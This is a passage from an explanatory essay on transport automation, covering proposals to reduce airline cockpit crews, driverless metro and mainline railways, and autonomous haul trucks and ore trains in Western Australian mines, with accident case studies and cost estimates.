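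Airlines also had little to gain financially from eMCO. Long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can sleep in turns, and eMCO would let two pilots do the same. If a third pilot costs $300 an hour, removing one from an aircraft that flies 4,500 hours a year would save $1.35 million. But duty-time limits restrict how long a crew may work, and the researchers found no sign that regulators planned to relax them for eMCO. Without that change, airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training but could not use two-pilot crews on much longer flights than they do now.

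### NASA's comparison of one and two pilots

NASA and the FAA compared crews of different sizes directly in a study that Randall Bailey, Lynda Kramer and colleagues published in 2017. Thirty-six airline pilots, paired as 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator that moved like a real aircraft. Some flights had two pilots throughout, some began with one pilot resting outside the cockpit, and some had only one pilot. The researchers then introduced failures in the aircraft's systems.

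The pilots overcame the failures in every case, including when alone. But lone pilots had a significantly higher workload and rated their own performance and the safety of the flight significantly lower. These results are encouraging evidence that one pilot can cope, but much weaker evidence that one pilot is as safe as two. Even 36 successful solo flights would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 8%.

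Another NASA team, led by Joel Lachter, tested whether the second pilot could work from the ground. Pairs of pilots flew difficult scenarios side by side and from separate rooms. They managed the flights in both arrangements but strongly preferred sitting together, and when apart they were sometimes unsure what the other was doing. The results make a remote copilot look plausible, although the pilots in the experiment had only one flight to follow and a reliable connection.

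### When a second pilot makes the difference

Pilots sometimes collapse or make mistakes, but this justifies a second pilot only if that pilot can notice the problem and take over in time, and can do both more reliably than the available machines. The second pilot must also prevent more accidents than they cause, a premise that defenders of the two-pilot crew rarely state.

Two-pilot crews have a strong record of landing safely when one pilot collapses. Between 1980 and 1989, 51 pilots on scheduled US airline flights became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights over the same period, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all in aircraft with one pilot. Rutten and colleagues take these figures from an FAA document, and the figures exaggerate the contrast if the records omit lone pilots who recovered. In October 2024, the captain of a Turkish Airlines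 A350 died on the way from Seattle to Istanbul, and the remaining crew landed in New York.

A second pilot can also take over in an emergency or share the work. When a window panel blew out of a British Airways jet in 1990 and the captain was sucked halfway out, cabin crew held on to him while the copilot landed. When birds disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 over New York in 2009, the captain steered towards the Hudson River while the copilot tried to restart them. All 155 people aboard survived. A lone pilot might have reached the river, but would have had to choose between steering and trying to restart the engines.

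Having two pilots in the cockpit did not prevent the loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009. The captain had left to rest, and two copilots were flying the Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One copilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings lost lift. The other told him to descend and briefly took control. Neither identified the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

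The two copilots' failures were not independent, because both had the same unreliable speed readings and little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. Automation would not necessarily have done better, because the A330's stall protection had switched off when it lost reliable speed data. The accident is therefore a good argument for better training and sensors, but not for removing a pilot. It also counts against eMCO, because everything happened in under four and a half minutes and a pilot woken from sleep may need half an hour to think clearly.

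On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings copilot deliberately crashed an Airbus A320 in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. After the captain left the cockpit, the copilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. The captain had about ten minutes but could not break down the reinforced door. Airways' *Europe Rejects Proposal to Fly With Just One Pilot* cites the crash as an argument against solo flying.

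The Germanwings crash disproves the claim that two pilots aboard are always enough. It also shows the danger of the unstated premise that pilots only prevent accidents, since a pilot caused this one. He was alone in the cockpit, as eMCO would routinely leave one pilot. EASA responded by recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, then relaxed this in 2016 to let airlines make their own assessment. A second person might have stopped the copilot. Medical checks are a weak substitute, because at least half of pilots' mental health problems go undetected, according to Rutten and colleagues. Automation that could overrule a suicidal pilot might prevent such a crash, but it would take away some of the captain's final authority and might overrule a sane pilot by mistake.

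### Manufacturers, unions and passengers

Manufacturers pressed to let one pilot fly alone during cruise before they had a cockpit ready to certify. Fortune's *airlines pushing one pilot in cockpit passenger jets instead of two* (2022) reported that an international council of aircraft makers had asked ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, for a plan to allow one pilot in less critical periods of flight. Airbus said it was studying whether two pilots could replace three. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports that Airbus and Dassault support limiting single-pilot flying to cruise and requiring pilots who fly alone to have more experience and better health.

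Stricter health rules could exclude many senior pilots. European pilots can fly commercially until 65 as part of a crew but only until 60 alone. ALPA's *aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025) reports the conclusion that pilots over 60 could not be certified for these operations, and that doctors need a new way to assess the risk before airlines adopt them.

The unions oppose any reduction. In August 2025 the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) told ICAO that eMCO was driven by labour costs and did not solve a safety problem. Their paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, adds that new pilots learn by working beside experienced ones for the whole flight. A simulator test of a single emergency would not measure that benefit, and its loss might take years to affect safety.

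Jobs are also at stake. The ITF campaign page *Safety Starts With 2* warns, "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." The unions' interest does not make their safety argument wrong, and the EU-funded study reached a similar conclusion on the main point. But union opposition alone cannot explain the European outcome, because EASA had been considering allowing solo cruise from 2027 despite that opposition.

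Fatigue can be used to argue both for and against eMCO. In a survey for the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, 76% of 7,200 pilots said they had briefly fallen asleep on duty in the past month, according to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026). Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, but if the figure is even roughly right, leaving one pilot alone for over two hours looks dangerous. Manufacturers can reply that pilots already fail to stay alert when two are on duty together, and that eMCO would give each a chance to sleep properly. The European study could not determine whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested.

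In 2017 the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people and found that 54% were unlikely to take a pilotless flight, while 17% were likely to. Younger people were more willing. The survey is a poor guide to how passengers would react to eMCO, because they would board an aircraft with two pilots and probably never know that one was asleep. It may not predict behaviour on pilotless flights either, since elevator passengers got used to riding without an operator quite quickly. But a passenger who distrusts an airline can choose another, so even a temporary loss of confidence could be expensive for the airline.

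### Smart cockpits and cargo aircraft

EASA had rejected fully single-pilot airliners by 2030 as unrealistic, but was still considering letting one pilot fly alone during cruise. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the agency moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030. EASA now wants manufacturers to build a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots, and to prove its value first with two pilots aboard.

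This approach would provide real data on false alarms and missed signs of fatigue without adding risk for passengers, but it could not show how people behave alone. It might also make the second pilot harder to remove. If smart cockpits make two-pilot flights safer, regulators will have to decide whether a lone pilot must match the safety of today's crews or that of two pilots with the new equipment. EASA's definition refers to "today's two-pilot operations", while the unions want any change to improve safety.

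Meanwhile, regulators are preparing for more capable software. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that developers demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne in September 2026, as EASA moved towards specific requirements for each area of aviation. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) schedules EASA's first decisions on trustworthy AI for 2027. Those rules concern how to show that an AI system is reliable, which manufacturers would need to do before regulators could accept software as a substitute for a copilot.

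The same plan lists fully autonomous cargo aircraft as an emerging business. Cargo flights carry fewer people and have no passengers to reassure, though a crash could still kill people on the ground. eMCO would be no easier to introduce on large cargo jets, because they usually have no cabin crew to check on a lone pilot. In 2018 the US Congress considered funding research into single-pilot cargo aircraft, but dropped the proposal after ALPA campaigned against it.

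Equal safety is an easier standard for small cargo aircraft to meet. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan for about 12 minutes with nobody aboard, while a pilot supervised from the ground. Caravans often carry freight with a single pilot, so the makers of a pilotless version would have to show that it is as safe as an aircraft flown by one pilot rather than two. It would still need a reliable radio link and a way to avoid other aircraft.

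## Metros, mainline trains and control of the surroundings

Railways look easier to automate than aviation because trains don't need to be steered and, unlike aircraft, can usually stop and wait for help when in trouble. Some metros have run without staff aboard since 1981, but nearly all mainline trains still have drivers.

The usual explanation is that driverless running depends on controlling the surroundings. Drivers watch for hazards that signalling cannot detect, such as a person on the track, a car on a level crossing or smoke in a carriage. A railway can run without drivers if it keeps such hazards away or detects them by machine, and if someone can reach a stranded train soon enough. A metro in tunnels and on viaducts can meet these conditions at a price some cities will pay. They are harder to meet on a national railway, which has thousands of kilometres of open track and level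 crossings where cars cross the line.

### Signals, brakes and grades of automation

Signallers lost some of their control to machinery long before drivers did. In a nineteenth-century signal box, the signaller pulled levers to move the signals and the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or another. A tired signaller could send two trains towards the same piece of track. From the 1850s, engineers linked the levers with an interlocking, a set of bars that blocked any lever whose movement would conflict with one already pulled. Relays, and later computers, replaced the bars.

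Automatic route setting then took over the routine choices. A computer compares the trains' positions with the timetable and requests each route from the interlocking, which blocks any conflicting routes. This lets one signaller supervise a much larger area, and in 2011 Britain's Network Rail planned to replace more than 800 signal boxes with 14 control centres.

Signallers still manage disruption. They decide which trains to hold or divert, and when equipment fails they can allow a driver to pass a red signal, which bypasses the interlocking. At Bad Aibling in Germany in February 2016, a signaller used a special signal to let a train onto a single track while another was coming the other way, and twelve people died in the collision.

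On the train itself, automatic train protection applies the brakes if a driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal. Automatic train operation goes further and does the driving. The grades of automation combine these functions:

| Grade | What the equipment does | What staff aboard do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Nothing | Drive by sight |
| GoA1 | Brakes if the driver breaks a limit | Drive and work the doors |
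| GoA2 | Also starts and stops the train | Close the doors, watch the track, take over in disruption |
| GoA3 | Drives with nobody at the front | Close the doors and deal with disruption |
| GoA4 | Also works the doors and handles disruption | No staff needed aboard |

A railway operating at Grade of Automation 3 (GoA3) needs a substitute for a driver who watches the track. At GoA4, it also needs a substitute for onboard staff who help passengers.

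### Doors, sensors and rescue

Most driverless metros keep people off the track with platform doors, which open only when a train has stopped behind them. The *World Report on Metro Automation 2018*, from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), found them at 77% of stations on fully automated lines. The other stations relied mainly on sensors that stop trains when something falls onto the track. Nuremberg used sensors when it converted an existing line, so a driverless metro can run without platform doors.

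However, sensors can react to harmless objects. Copenhagen's metro opened in 2002 with platform doors at its underground stations and obstacle detectors at those above ground. Unlike a driver, the detectors could not reliably tell a newspaper from a child. They raised so many false alarms that the metro replaced them with doors in 2014–15, according to WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (2025), a proposal by the agency that runs Washington's Metro.

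If a driverless train breaks down, control-room staff can talk to the passengers, restart some equipment remotely or send another train to push it. If that fails, someone has to walk to the train. Metro stops are 1,376 metres apart on average worldwide, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), so a train stuck halfway between two stops is about 690 metres, or nine minutes on foot, from the nearest platform. Staff must also cut the power and make the track safe before anyone sets out, which adds to the delay.

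The lack of crew matters most when passengers must evacuate. In October 2021 an earthquake derailed an unattended train on Tokyo's elevated Nippori-Toneri Liner. Investigators stressed that such lines need a plan for guiding passengers to safety when no crew is aboard.

### From Kobe to China

Kobe opened the first unattended urban line in 1981, on a short elevated route to an artificial island. Lille followed in 1983 with small trains and platform doors. By 2000, 13 cities had such lines, but they totalled only 205 km.

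UITP counted 2,279 km of automated metro lines in 60 cities at the end of 2023, or 11% of the world's metro length. An earlier study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger gave 1,686 km and 9% for 2023, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a metro. Both totals are below UITP's 2018 forecast that the length would triple from 1,026 km by 2023.

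China has since added more than any other country. It had 1,925 km of GoA4 line on 30 June 2026, according to *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (毛 and 包, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua. Fully automated lines of all kinds still made up only 15.6% of the country's urban rail.

These totals overstate how many trains run without staff, because they count every line that is capable of it. Tianjin's Line 8, for example, opened at GoA4 on 28 November 2026, but a photograph in Xinhua's *Tianjin Metro Line 8 and its extension line officially start initial operation* (2026) shows a staff member monitoring the train from the driver's cab that day.

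Most driverless lines have been driverless since they opened. In 2018, UITP expected conversions of existing lines to make up less than 7% of the growth in driverless lines over the next decade. It attributed this to the difficulty of rebuilding a railway while it carries passengers. A new line can be built with straight platforms, platform doors and suitable trains, much as new office towers got automatic elevators before old ones did.

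### Paris and London

Paris automated Line 1, its busiest metro line, while keeping it in service. The line had opened in 1900, and officials decided to automate it in 2004. Crews installed platform doors mostly at night, and the first driverless trains entered service in November 2011. They shared the track with driver-operated trains for about a year, until the last of those left service in December 2012. The conversion cost roughly €600 million, including new trains.

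The Paris operator, RATP, promised its drivers that nobody would lose a job. Some moved to other lines and others trained as control room supervisors. RATP later converted Line 4 to driverless operation and plans to convert Line 13 by 2035. Paris has some of Europe's most strike-prone transport unions, so strong unions alone cannot explain why a city keeps its drivers.

London automated driving much earlier, but it automated only part of the operator's job. On the Victoria line, which opened in 1968, the operator closes the doors and presses two buttons, and the train drives itself to the next station. London replaced the line's trains and signals between 2009 and 2012, while Paris was converting Line 1, but kept the operators. It had the money for a major rebuild and access to the same technology, so it could have removed them as Paris did.

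The tunnels are part of the reason Paris removed drivers from Line 1 and London kept them on the Victoria line. Line 1 runs in a wide tunnel with two tracks. The Victoria line has a separate tube for each track, barely wider than the train, so in an evacuation passengers have to leave through the end of the train and walk along the rails. London also has many curved platforms, where platform doors are hard to fit. In an analysis leaked in 2020, Transport for London estimated that driverless conversion would cost about £7 billion and judged it poor value for money. The unions also opposed conversion, and we cannot separate their influence from the cost of the tunnels by comparing the two cities.

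London's Docklands Light Railway uses a third arrangement. Its trains have driven themselves since it opened in 1987. An attendant on board closes the doors, helps passengers and can drive if the equipment fails, but does not have to sit at the front waiting for that to happen. Most of the line runs above ground, where evacuation is easier.

### Washington's return to manual driving

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traced the crash to a track circuit. These circuits run a current through the rails and detect a train when its wheels connect the two rails. A stray signal made the stretch of track under the stopped train appear empty.

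The circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days. Trains lost their speed commands in the faulty stretch, but none had stopped there undetected until the train that was hit slowed behind another and stopped entirely inside it. The control system then commanded the train behind it to run at 55 mph.

That train was driving itself. Its operator pressed the emergency brake too late, because a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train. The NTSB added that people tend to trust a system that has always worked, and cited Parasuraman's 1993 engine-monitoring experiment. After a similar fault near Rosslyn station in 2005, operators did brake in time to avoid two collisions. WMATA then devised a better test for the circuits, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed after the 2009 crash knew about it.

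After the crash, WMATA switched every train to manual driving. This did not repair the fault, and operators would still have received the same 55 mph command. Manual driving could help only by keeping them more alert, and it introduced operator errors and uneven braking. WMATA nevertheless kept it for more than 15 years. The agency's chief executive, Randy Clarke, says in Fortune's *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026) that the crash "paralyzed" its plans for automation.

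Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the whole system on 15 June 2025, with operators still in the cab. WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025) reports that end-to-end trips on the Red Line became eight minutes shorter and that no train under automatic control had passed a red signal. But *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025), from the local safety regulator, WMSC, reports that trains overran stations more often than under manual driving. The operator of the train that was hit in 2009 was driving by hand because he distrusted the automatic station stops. An overrun is a nuisance at an open platform, but where there are platform doors, passengers cannot get out until the train lines up with them.

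### The Yokohama reversal

On 1 June 2019, a passenger train with no staff aboard left a terminus in Yokohama in the wrong direction. It travelled about 25 metres and hit the buffers, injuring 17 of the 25 people aboard, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board. A wire that carried the command to change direction had broken, so the motors kept their previous setting. The control equipment did not check which way the train was moving.

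At a typical metro acceleration of one metre per second squared, a train covers 25 metres in about seven seconds. A driver would probably have felt the mistake at once and braked. SoraNews24 (2019) reported that three people were monitoring the line from its headquarters, but none noticed until the train had made its emergency stop. This is better evidence for having someone aboard than the Washington crash, where the operator could not see the danger in time.

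After three days, the line reopened with drivers at the controls. According to The Japan Times (2019), Japan's transport minister said driverless service would resume once the company had found the cause and taken measures against it. Driverless service resumed at the end of August.

Yokohama returned to driverless running in three months because it had a single fault engineers could find and fix. Washington had neglected maintenance across its system, and investigators blamed its whole approach to safety. Washington also already had an operator in every cab, so it could easily keep driving manually, whereas a line built for driverless trains has to find drivers for every day it runs manually.

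### Safety and cost at GoA4

Driverless metros have a good safety record, but they also tend to be newer and to have platform doors, so the record cannot show how much of the benefit comes from removing drivers. The doors would prevent falls and suicides with or without a driver. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026) reports that six people died on Washington's tracks in 2024, eight in 2025 and ten in 2026 by July. The agency expects doors to cut deaths and trespassing by 80–100%.

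Doors are a smaller hazard. In January 2022 a passenger on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 died after becoming trapped between the train and the platform doors. Manual driving can also cause accidents on automated lines. In May 2021 a person manually driving an empty train on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur went the wrong way and hit an automatic train head-on, injuring more than 200 people.

Washington's plans for the Red Line, which has 27 stations, put a price on each step:

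| | New signalling only | Full automation with platform doors |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $0.9–1.1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Lower operating costs, per year | Up to $6 million | Up to $13 million |
| Extra fares, per year | Up to $10 million | Up to $14 million |
| Benefits to the region, per year | Up to $58 million | Up to $93 million |

Full automation would cost WMATA at least $700 million more than new signalling but improve its finances by only about $11 million a year. The agency also expects to save about $150 million more on railcars and yards. Even then, it would need about 50 years to recover the extra money from savings and fares. The case depends on the benefits to the region, mainly passengers' time and lives saved, and much of that benefit comes from the platform doors.

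Wages matter more when a city wants to run extra trains. WMATA estimates that full automation would cut the cost of adding service by up to 41%, compared with 4% for new signalling alone, because the extra trains would need no extra operators. This favours driverless trains where passengers want frequent service all day.

In April 2026 the agency's board approved a $913 million Red Line project. The money would cover little more than the signalling, although Washington Examiner's *Metro board votes to automate Red Line fully with driverless trains* (2026) described the project as a full conversion. By July the plan with platform doors and automation would cost $1.6 billion, according to Global Mass Transit's *WMATA lays out USD1.6 billion plan to add platform doors* (2026). Experts from the Copenhagen, Honolulu, London and Madrid metros supported the goal of GoA4 but told the agency to work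 out the cost of doors at all 27 stations.

Ryan (2026) reports in *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* that the operators' union calls full automation premature while the system still needs about $15 billion of repairs. The union is worried about jobs as well as passengers' safety. Its point about repairs is hard to dismiss after the 2009 crash, because a driverless line depends even more on maintenance.

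Madrid began rebuilding Line 6, its busiest metro line, for driverless trains in March 2025, closing sections of the line to finish faster than Paris did. Europa Press' *La automatizada L6 de Metro se estrenará a finales de marzo* (2026) gives late March 2027 as the start of driverless service.

### Mainline trains

Mainline railways differ from metros in several ways at once:

| | Sealed metro | Mainline railway |
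|---|---|---|
| Access to the track | Tunnels, viaducts, platform doors | Open land, level crossings |
| Trains | Usually one type and one operator | Fast, slow and freight trains of several companies |
| Distance needed to stop | About 250 m from 80 km/h | About 1.4 km from 160 km/h |
| Distance from help | Usually under 1 km | Sometimes tens of kilometres |

The stopping distances come from d = v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate (here 1 m/s² for the metro and 0.7 m/s² for the mainline train). Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, so a fast train needs sensors that can recognise a person or a car more than a kilometre away, in rain and around bends.

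If a driver at 160 km/h sees a car on the track 400 metres ahead and brakes immediately, the train still hits it at about 135 km/h. On fast lines, the driver is therefore often more useful after a collision than before it. They can warn trains on the next track, inspect the damage and keep passengers from climbing down in front of another train.

Sealing a mainline railway would be extremely expensive. WMATA, which runs Washington's metro, expects platform doors across its system to cost $2.1 billion, or about $21 million for each of its 98 stations. At the same price per station, doors for the roughly 2,600 stations on Britain's national network would cost about $55 billion. Platform doors would also be hard to line up with the trains, because different types of train have doors in different places. The track between stations would still be open.

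London's Elizabeth line, which opened in 2022, is close to a controlled test of how surroundings affect automation, because the train, the driver and the employer stay the same while the surroundings change. In the central tunnels, which have platform doors, the trains drive themselves with a driver in the cab, and they can reverse at the end of the section without a driver at the controls. On the surface, they share tracks with other trains, and the driver takes over. The signalling also changes between the two sections, so it is impossible to tell from this line alone whether the signalling or the surroundings matter more.

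Some cities have removed drivers from ordinary railways by turning them into metros. Montreal converted part of a commuter line and fitted platform doors at every station. Sydney closed a suburban line for about two years and reopened it in October 2026 as part of a 66 km driverless route. Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026) puts the cost of the whole project at A$23 billion, twice the first estimate, though most of that paid for tunnels and stations rather than automation.

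Automation on mainline railways has mostly stopped at GoA2, in which the train drives itself with a driver in the cab. Thameslink trains have run this way through central London since 2018, and some Hamburg suburban trains have since 2021. In 2025 the Czech signalling company AŽD began carrying passengers on a rural line in a self-driving railcar, with a driver ready to take over. Outside mining, where driverless ore trains cross remote parts of Australia, no mainline railway runs regular trains without staff aboard.

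Japan has gone furthest towards replacing drivers with other staff. Since March 2024, JR Kyushu has run trains on its Kashii Line with an attendant at the front who does not need a driver's licence, an arrangement Japanese engineers call GoA2.5. The attendant presses an emergency stop if something is on the track and leads passengers out in an evacuation. The line has level crossings, which shows that they do not always require a qualified driver, though JR Kyushu still wants a person looking ahead.

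Another Japanese company, JR East, plans to run high-speed trains between Tokyo and Niigata with staff aboard but no drivers in the mid-2030s. Those trains are much faster than the Kashii Line's and would be harder to automate if speed were the main obstacle. But the high-speed line is fenced and has no level crossings or freight trains.

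## Mines and the closed site with one owner

A mining company owns the driverless trains that carry ore across the Pilbara, a hot, thinly populated part of Western Australia that produces much of the world's iron ore. The same company runs the track, the mines and the ports. Since 2008, mining companies in the region have also removed the drivers from hundreds of trucks.

The usual explanation for why mines removed drivers combines three conditions. A mine is a closed site, so nearly everyone near its vehicles has been trained to work around them. One company controls the land and the vehicles, pays for the automation and keeps the savings. Drivers are also expensive, because many fly in from Perth or further away and the company houses and feeds them while they work. If all three conditions were necessary, driverless vehicles would be found only in places like the Pilbara.

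### How a driverless truck works

A large haul truck carries nearly 300 tonnes of rock at a time from a digger to a crusher or dump. Staff first enter every road into a digital map. A central computer gives each truck a destination and reserves a stretch of road ahead of it, called its permission line. The truck finds its position by precise satellite navigation and checks for obstacles with radar and lasers, according to MIT Technology Review. It stops if it loses its network connection.

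Water carts, graders and pickup trucks driven by people share the roads with the driverless trucks. They broadcast their positions, and a screen in the cab shows where the driverless trucks are about to go. The control system sets a safety zone around each staffed vehicle and stops any driverless truck whose path would enter it. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort that has it.

Driverless trucks are worse than people at judging the road. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US government, describes trucks that could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle and braked hard for both. The trucks also could not detect a wet road. A driver slows down when it rains, but a driverless truck keeps its speed until someone in the pit reports the rain and a controller sets a lower limit.

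The controllers work at screens, some in remote operations centres. Rio Tinto, one of the largest iron ore producers, runs its Pilbara trucks, trains and drills from a centre in Perth, 1,500 km away. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a controller who looked after about 25 trucks on average, with a "builder" who planned the trucks' work. They also cite a researcher who saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. These controllers had too much to do, the opposite of the problem Bainbridge worried about.

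Mines also still need mechanics, network technicians, and people to drive bulldozers and diggers. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that companies thought automating diggers wasn't worth the cost and added risk. Driverless trucks have made the digger operator's job harder, because they arrive so steadily that the loading never stops.

### The cost of a driver

Someone who works 12-hour shifts, two weeks on and two weeks off, works about 1,950 hours a year after leave and sickness, so a truck running all 8,760 hours of the year needs about 4.5 drivers. Suppose each driver, controller and builder costs $150,000 a year, including flights and lodging, and one controller and one builder are on shift for every 25 trucks. The second column shows the result if everyone costs a quarter as much.

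| Per truck, per year | At $150,000 a person | At $37,500 a person |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers no longer needed | $675,000 | $169,000 |
| Share of controllers and builders | $54,000 | $13,500 |
| Saving | $621,000 | $155,000 |
| Time to recover $1–3 million | 1.6–4.8 years | 6–19 years |

The table's pay and rosters are illustrative, and it omits the cost of the network and the technicians who maintain it. The conversion cost of $1–3 million a truck is only a rough guide because it comes from an anonymous blog, Minermundo's *Autonomous Haulage Update* (2026). Even so, savings on high wages could pay for a conversion within a few years, while savings on low wages alone might not pay for it within the truck's life.

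Removing drivers saves more than their wages. Skillings Mining Review reports Rio Tinto's estimate that a driverless truck works about 700 more hours a year, because it does not stop for meals or shift changes, and that haulage costs 15% less. If a staffed truck works 6,000 hours a year, nine driverless trucks can do the work of ten. Pitts, writing in the trade press, puts the total saving at about $0.51 per tonne, including $0.25 for labour. These figures come from companies and an industry magazine, which have reasons to choose the best examples, but they suggest that a mine with low-paid drivers could still gain from removing them.

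### Collisions with staffed vehicles

Between January 2010 and May 2021, mines in Western Australia reported 53 incidents involving driverless trucks to the state regulator. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a human driver entered a driverless truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten, a driverless truck lost traction on a wet road.

One night in August 2014, a driverless truck collided with a water cart at Jimblebar, a mine owned by Rio Tinto's rival BHP. A controller had directed the truck to turn right and loop round to a digger. The turn existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground, and the driver of the oncoming cart did not realise that the truck would turn across the road. The cart had a screen for monitoring the truck's path, but a driver watching a dark road can easily miss a new line on it. The truck detected the cart while travelling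 at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* attributes the collision to poor control over changes to the road map.

In December 2019 two workers were nearly hurt because they misunderstood why two trucks had stopped. A communications trailer had failed, and the trucks were waiting because staffed vehicles nearby had gone offline. Staff wrongly thought that the trucks themselves had lost their connection. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* explains that staff then deactivated the staffed vehicles, which removed the last safety bubble. The trucks sounded their horns and drove off as the workers were about to board. One worker climbed into the cab and took control, while the other jumped clear. The trucks behaved as designed, but the design depended on people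 on the ground knowing which kind of stop was safe to approach.

The evidence that driverless trucks have fewer incidents is mixed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that Jimblebar's incident rate fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between 2014 and 2018, as driverless trucks arrived. But *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) found average rates of 968 for staffed trucks and 866 for driverless ones at a mine in the same state over the same years. The studies may have counted incidents or hours differently. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its staffed ones, but most of the driverless sites were in Australia and might have been safer anyway.

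Driverless trucks have a clearer advantage in limiting the harm an incident can do. In 2018, lightning struck an empty driverless truck and blew up a tyre, which damaged the cab, but nobody was inside.

### AutoHaul

Rio Tinto's driverless railway, AutoHaul, is the best test of the claim that a heavy mainline train needs a driver. A typical train has 240 wagons, is 2.5 km long, and weighs about 28,000 tonnes loaded. The network has 1,700 km of track and links 16 mines to four port terminals. An average round trip covers 800 km and takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading.

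Rio Tinto had considered driverless trains since the 1990s and tested the idea after studies in 2006–07, but paused the project when the market fell in 2009–10. Railway Age gives an early budget of US$518 million, and the final cost was $940 million, about 80% more. The company planned to finish in 2015 but took until the end of 2018. Part of the difficulty was rebuilding a busy railway. Jackson, who interviewed a Rio Tinto manager for a railway magazine, reports that workshops had to fit new brakes to 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons while ore production was rising by 30%.

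Rio Tinto's trains first drove themselves with drivers aboard who could intervene. By the time the national rail safety regulator approved driverless running in May 2018, automatic trains were covering more than 65% of the kilometres travelled, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval*. Keeping drivers aboard let the company gain operating experience without relying on the automation alone, and EASA now wants aircraft makers to do the same with smart cockpits. On 10 July 2018 a train carried ore 280 km from Tom Price to the port at Cape Lambert with nobody on board.

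The railway is not sealed, because it has 42 level crossings with warning equipment, some of them on major highways. *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, a paper from the supplier by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues, describes lasers that detect anything left on a crossing. The signalling then withdraws the train's permission to proceed, and controllers in Perth can check the crossing by camera.

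A loaded train travelling at 80 km/h needs about 1.6 km to stop, at an illustrative braking rate of 0.15 m/s². The lasers can therefore save a car that has been stuck for more than a minute, which a driver might not see from that distance. Neither the lasers nor a driver can save a car that pulls out just in front of the train.

Other equipment does what a driver would do after something goes wrong. Trackside sensors detect overheated bearings and dragging parts, and an impact detector stops the train so that a controller can review the video. Some former drivers now work in response teams along the line, which repair stranded trains or drive them away by hand. Sneider reports the supplier's figure that 98% of trips finish as planned. If a trip is one 40-hour cycle and 51 trains are running, the other 2% is about four trips a week, so the teams have regular work. Drivers also still operate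 trains in the port yards and at two of the mines.

Automatic trains keep better time. On a section that takes about 25 minutes, drivers varied by five minutes either way, while the automatic system varied by 30 seconds. Rio Tinto says the largest safety gain came from ending many of the long car journeys drivers made to change shifts in remote places. The railway's extra capacity had not yet produced more ore by the 2024 financial year, when the company shipped 322.6 million tonnes, compared with 338 million in 2018. However, problems at the mines can hold shipments down even when the railway runs well.

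AutoHaul also has accidents. Just after midnight on 13 May 2024, a driverless train hit stationary wagons about 80 km from Karratha, damaging 22 wagons and three locomotives. Rio Tinto said nobody was in the immediate vicinity, but the union said five people were working further along the stopped train, according to OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*. QMEB's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry* reports that the five had been repairing a breakdown and were warned to get out. To stop the train, a driver would have had to see the wagons from far away in the dark or notice earlier that something was wrong.

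Drivers cause such collisions too. Ten weeks earlier, the driver of a BHP ore train had run into the back of another at low speed in a Port Hedland yard. The ATSB found that poor sleep and stress had contributed (*Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision*, 2024).

AutoHaul is weakest at detecting what is on the track ahead between crossings. The rail safety regulator, ONRSR, lists work by Rio Tinto on trackside devices that would make a train sound its horn before it reaches people working on the line. The company was also studying cameras that could tell a person from an animal. It had started running driverless trains without such cameras, and their absence is easier to accept where people are rarely on the track.

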